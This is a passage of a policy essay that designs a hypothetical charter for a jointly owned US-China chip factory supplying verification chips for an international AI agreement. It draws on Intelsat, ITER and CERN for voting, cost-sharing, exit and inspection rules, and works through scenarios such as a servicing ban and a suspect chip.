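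The 1973 rules would fail badly in a factory with only five members. Any four members would have at least 70 percent of the votes, so the first route would let the others outvote the United States or China. Under the second route, "all but three" members would mean two members, so the two smallest could decide everything with 20 percent of the votes between them.

The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and launched a competing system in 1971, so Intelsat did not have to protect two rivals from each other. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) would also keep China out of the founding group. It gives the United States 52 percent of the votes and requires major decisions to have two-thirds of the votes and the support of two-thirds of the nine founders. China could buy in later, but even if it bought the whole 23 percent on offer to later members,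 it could not block anything. This could suit an AI project led by the United States, but not a verification factory, which is pointless unless China trusts the chips. According to a footnote in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the plan's author has become more hesitant about whether an international AGI project is desirable at all.

Intelsat's 60-day deadline is still worth copying, and so is its use of an outside manager. An American company, Comsat, ran Intelsat's satellites for the first 15 years. A jointly owned chip factory would also need an experienced operator, but the operator would have to come from a third country because it would have the best opportunities to tamper.

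### The other rules

| Part | Closest precedent | Rule in the hypothetical charter |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | ITER and CERN | The organization owns the plant, and each rival owns its inspection instruments |
| Cash or goods | CERN, with ITER's fixed shares | Cash, except for the host's land, power and water |
| Purchasing | CERN, changed | The organization buys everything, without balancing orders by country |
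| Posts | Neither | American and Chinese staff work in pairs wherever somebody could alter a chip |
| Host law | ITER, changed | The host's safety law applies, with binding arbitration over who pays |
| Secrets | ITER, changed | Both rivals' inspectors can read the process recipes on site but cannot copy them |
| Exit | ITER, changed | A member can leave at any time but owes its full share of construction |

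**Ownership.** The organization owns the production line, so no member can take machines home in a dispute. Each rival owns its own inspection instruments, because a Chinese inspector has little reason to trust a microscope that Americans maintain. Like CERN's Convention, the charter has no end date.

When members contribute cash instead of goods, the organization can choose its own machines and all members share any overruns. If American machines added €1.5 billion to the cost, the United States would pay its 30 percent share, €450 million, whereas at ITER it would pay the whole amount. The shares are fixed because under CERN's scale, which is based on national income, the United States would pay more than China and, if votes were weighted, have more votes.

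In their 2006 procurement document, published by the European Commission, even ITER's negotiators reserved packages that needed "strong design integration and/or on-site installation" for the organization to buy itself. Almost everything in a fab fits that description. As a compromise for governments that prefer to sign contracts at home, the document also allows a Domestic Agency to pay for a component and hand over technical control to the ITER Organization, including the power to stop the work. The hypothetical charter could allow this arrangement as an exception.

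**Purchasing.** CERN's return coefficients help keep its members content, but they would push the chip factory to choose suppliers for reasons unrelated to security. The owners would do better to accept that most of the equipment money will go to the few countries that make the machines.

Each rival has a guaranteed number of jobs on the production line. Suppose there are 20 places where somebody could alter a chip, and both an American and a Chinese engineer must be present at each one around the clock. Each country would need about five engineers per place, each working 35 hours, to cover the 168 hours in a week. The plant would therefore need 100 American and 100 Chinese engineers for these jobs alone.

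That is well below the 300 posts each rival would get in proportion to its contribution. But the United States fills only about 42 percent of its proportional share of posts at ITER. At that rate it would send about 127 people to the factory, and illness or resignations could easily leave it short. The charter should therefore require each rival to keep trained substitutes. Managers would fill the other posts on merit.

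**Secrets.** ITER's members can refuse any transfer that their export laws forbid, and CERN's Convention lets a member withhold information if it believes sharing it would harm its security. Either clause would let one rival hide what the other needed to inspect. In the hypothetical charter, each member instead grants export licences for an agreed list of machines, parts and services before construction starts, and those licences last as long as the plant. A company can supply a process that could alter a chip only if it lets inspectors from both sides read the recipe. Some of the best companies would probably refuse, which is another reason to use older technology.

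### Shock one: the United States bans servicing

Suppose that, despite these licences, Congress forbids American companies to service their machines at the plant. A similar bipartisan American bill would bar the Dutch company ASML from selling or servicing chipmaking machines in China, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). It would cover support for machines already delivered and give allies 150 days to bring their export controls into line, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China’s Access*. The bill concerns machines in China, but a later law could cover a plant elsewhere that China partly owned.

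The plant's council could not overrule Congress, so it could decide only how to respond. Using new suppliers normally requires American consent, which the United States would be unlikely to give. The charter therefore includes a deadline taken from Intelsat. If a member's ban has stopped servicing for 60 days, that member loses its veto over replacing the affected machines, and the others decide by two-thirds of all votes. Without the United States, the other four members hold 70 percent of the votes, so all four must agree. The United States keeps its veto over the chip's design, and its inspectors can examine the new machines.

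The country that imposed the ban pays to replace the machines. If that costs €400 million, the United States owes all of it, not just the €120 million that would match its 30 percent share. Because a country might refuse to pay, each rival deposits €300 million with a bank in a neutral country before construction begins. If the United States refuses, its deposit covers the first €300 million. The other owners advance the remaining €100 million and deduct it from whatever the United States would receive if it left.

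Production continues at first, because the plant keeps six months of spare parts and has its own engineers, trained by the manufacturers in routine repairs. After that, one or both lines might have to stop, and the AI agreement would draw on the two-year reserve. The replacement machines could not come from China, because the United States would not trust them. The two smaller members should therefore be countries that make such equipment, such as the Netherlands and Japan, although Washington might pressure their companies too.

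### Shock two: China leaves in year six

Neither treaty would have allowed a withdrawal this early. ITER's members could not give notice for the first ten years, and CERN's could not for the first seven. The hypothetical charter has no waiting period because a rival that wanted to leave could keep its engineers at home, and a formal departure with a known date is better than that.

China can decide to leave without the other owners' consent. Suppose the plant took five years to build and China gives notice in March of year six, the first year of production. Under the timing rule that ITER and CERN share, it leaves at the end of year seven, 21 months later. It has already paid its €3 billion for construction, and it pays its share of the running costs until it leaves.

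If those costs are €1 billion a year, the others then have to pay another €300 million between them. The American bill rises from €300 million to €429 million, the host's from €200 million to €286 million, and each smaller member's from €100 million to €143 million.

China should also get some money back. A member that leaves ITER has no claim on the machine, and if CERN closed, only its remaining members would share any surplus. Under either rule, the United States would gain by driving China out. The charter therefore requires the other members to buy China's share at an independent valuation or sell the plant and give China its part of the proceeds. If the plant had lost a fifth of its value by then, the share would be worth €2.4 billion, less anything China owed. The other members could pay in instalments over ten years, so that a sudden departure would not bankrupt the organization.

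Both lines keep running during the notice period, with Chinese inspectors present, and each rival takes half of the reserve. When China leaves, the plant destroys the masks and stops making verification chips. The United States would then have 43 percent of the votes and nobody from China would be watching, so China could not trust anything the plant made afterwards. The remaining members could run the plant as an ordinary fab. If the AI agreement survived, its parties would have about two years to find another source of verification chips.

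### Shock three: the host's regulator closes a line

Fabs use toxic gases. Suppose a gas leaks, and the host's safety regulator closes the line that makes verification chips. The regulator decides alone, as the French regulator does at ITER. The council has no vote on reopening the line and should not have one, because people living nearby would bear the risk.

Who pays for a closure depends on its cause. If the plant was at fault, the members share the cost. A €150 million closure would cost each rival €45 million, the host €30 million and each smaller member €15 million. If the host closed the line because of its own new rule, it pays the whole €150 million, unless the rule follows an international standard.

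This distinction comes from ITER, whose headquarters agreement applies it only to decommissioning. The negotiators' 2006 cost-sharing document, also published by the European Commission, extends it to construction. Euratom must take responsibility for material cost increases caused by significant changes in French regulations after ITER first applied for its licence, so on paper Europe alone should pay for them.

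One rival might suspect that the host closed the line as a favour to the other. The charter lets any member take that complaint to arbitration without the host's consent. The arbitrators can order the host to pay for an unjustified closure, which makes a false safety claim expensive, but they cannot order it to reopen the line, because a restart might be dangerous.

Production of verification chips moves to the second line, which already meets the same security standard, and the owners lose income from the ordinary chips that line would have made. If the regulator closed the whole site, the reserve would last two years. That might not be enough, because ITER was still waiting for permission to weld its reactor together more than four years after the French regulator first refused.

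### Shock four: inspectors find a suspect chip

If a Chinese inspector examines a chip under a microscope and finds a connection that is not in the agreed design, China might hesitate to accuse the United States or be too eager to do so. The charter avoids both problems by making the next steps automatic whenever an inspector records a mismatch.

Arms control experience supports triggering inspections automatically. In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari examined verification in 33 treaties and recommend automatic triggers for AI inspections. They found that states tend not to demand special inspections when a great power protects the suspect, and at this plant the suspect could be a great power itself.

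The same study found that treaties between two states rely on the parties' own inspectors 95 percent of the time, whereas treaties among many states use an institution's inspectors about half the time. The hypothetical plant has five members, but the distrust is mainly between the United States and China. It should therefore use both kinds of inspectors, with an American team, a Chinese team and a team of its own.

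Each team tests 20 more chips from different wafers printed with the same masks. If a quarter of the chips had the extra connection, a team would have about a 0.3 percent chance of finding none in its sample. If every chip has it, the fault is probably in the design or the masks. If only a few do, a faulty machine or sabotage during one shift is more likely.

Each rival can refuse any batch without proving anything, because no vote should force it to rely on a chip it distrusts. A refusal wastes little, since a batch of 25 wafers, or 12,500 chips, is only about an hour's output from one line. To discourage a rival from abusing the right by refusing everything, if it refuses more than 5 percent of the batches in a year and no team has found a mismatch in them, it pays for the excess.

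All five members pay for the investigation and the discarded chips in proportion to their shares. If arbitrators later trace the alteration to a member or a supplier, that party pays instead. The arbitrators will often fail to trace it, because a skilled saboteur would leave little evidence and the rivals would suspect each other of planting any that was found.

The line keeps running while the teams work, but its chips go into a sealed store. If the fault is in the masks, production of verification chips stops until both rivals approve new masks, and every reserve chip made with the old ones is suspect too. The reserve should therefore contain chips of two designs, created by separate teams of engineers. The worst case is a fault in chips that data centres already use, since replacing millions of them could take many months. Until then, the United States and China would have to check each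 other by other means, such as human inspectors or Cankaya's method of repeating a sample of the computations.
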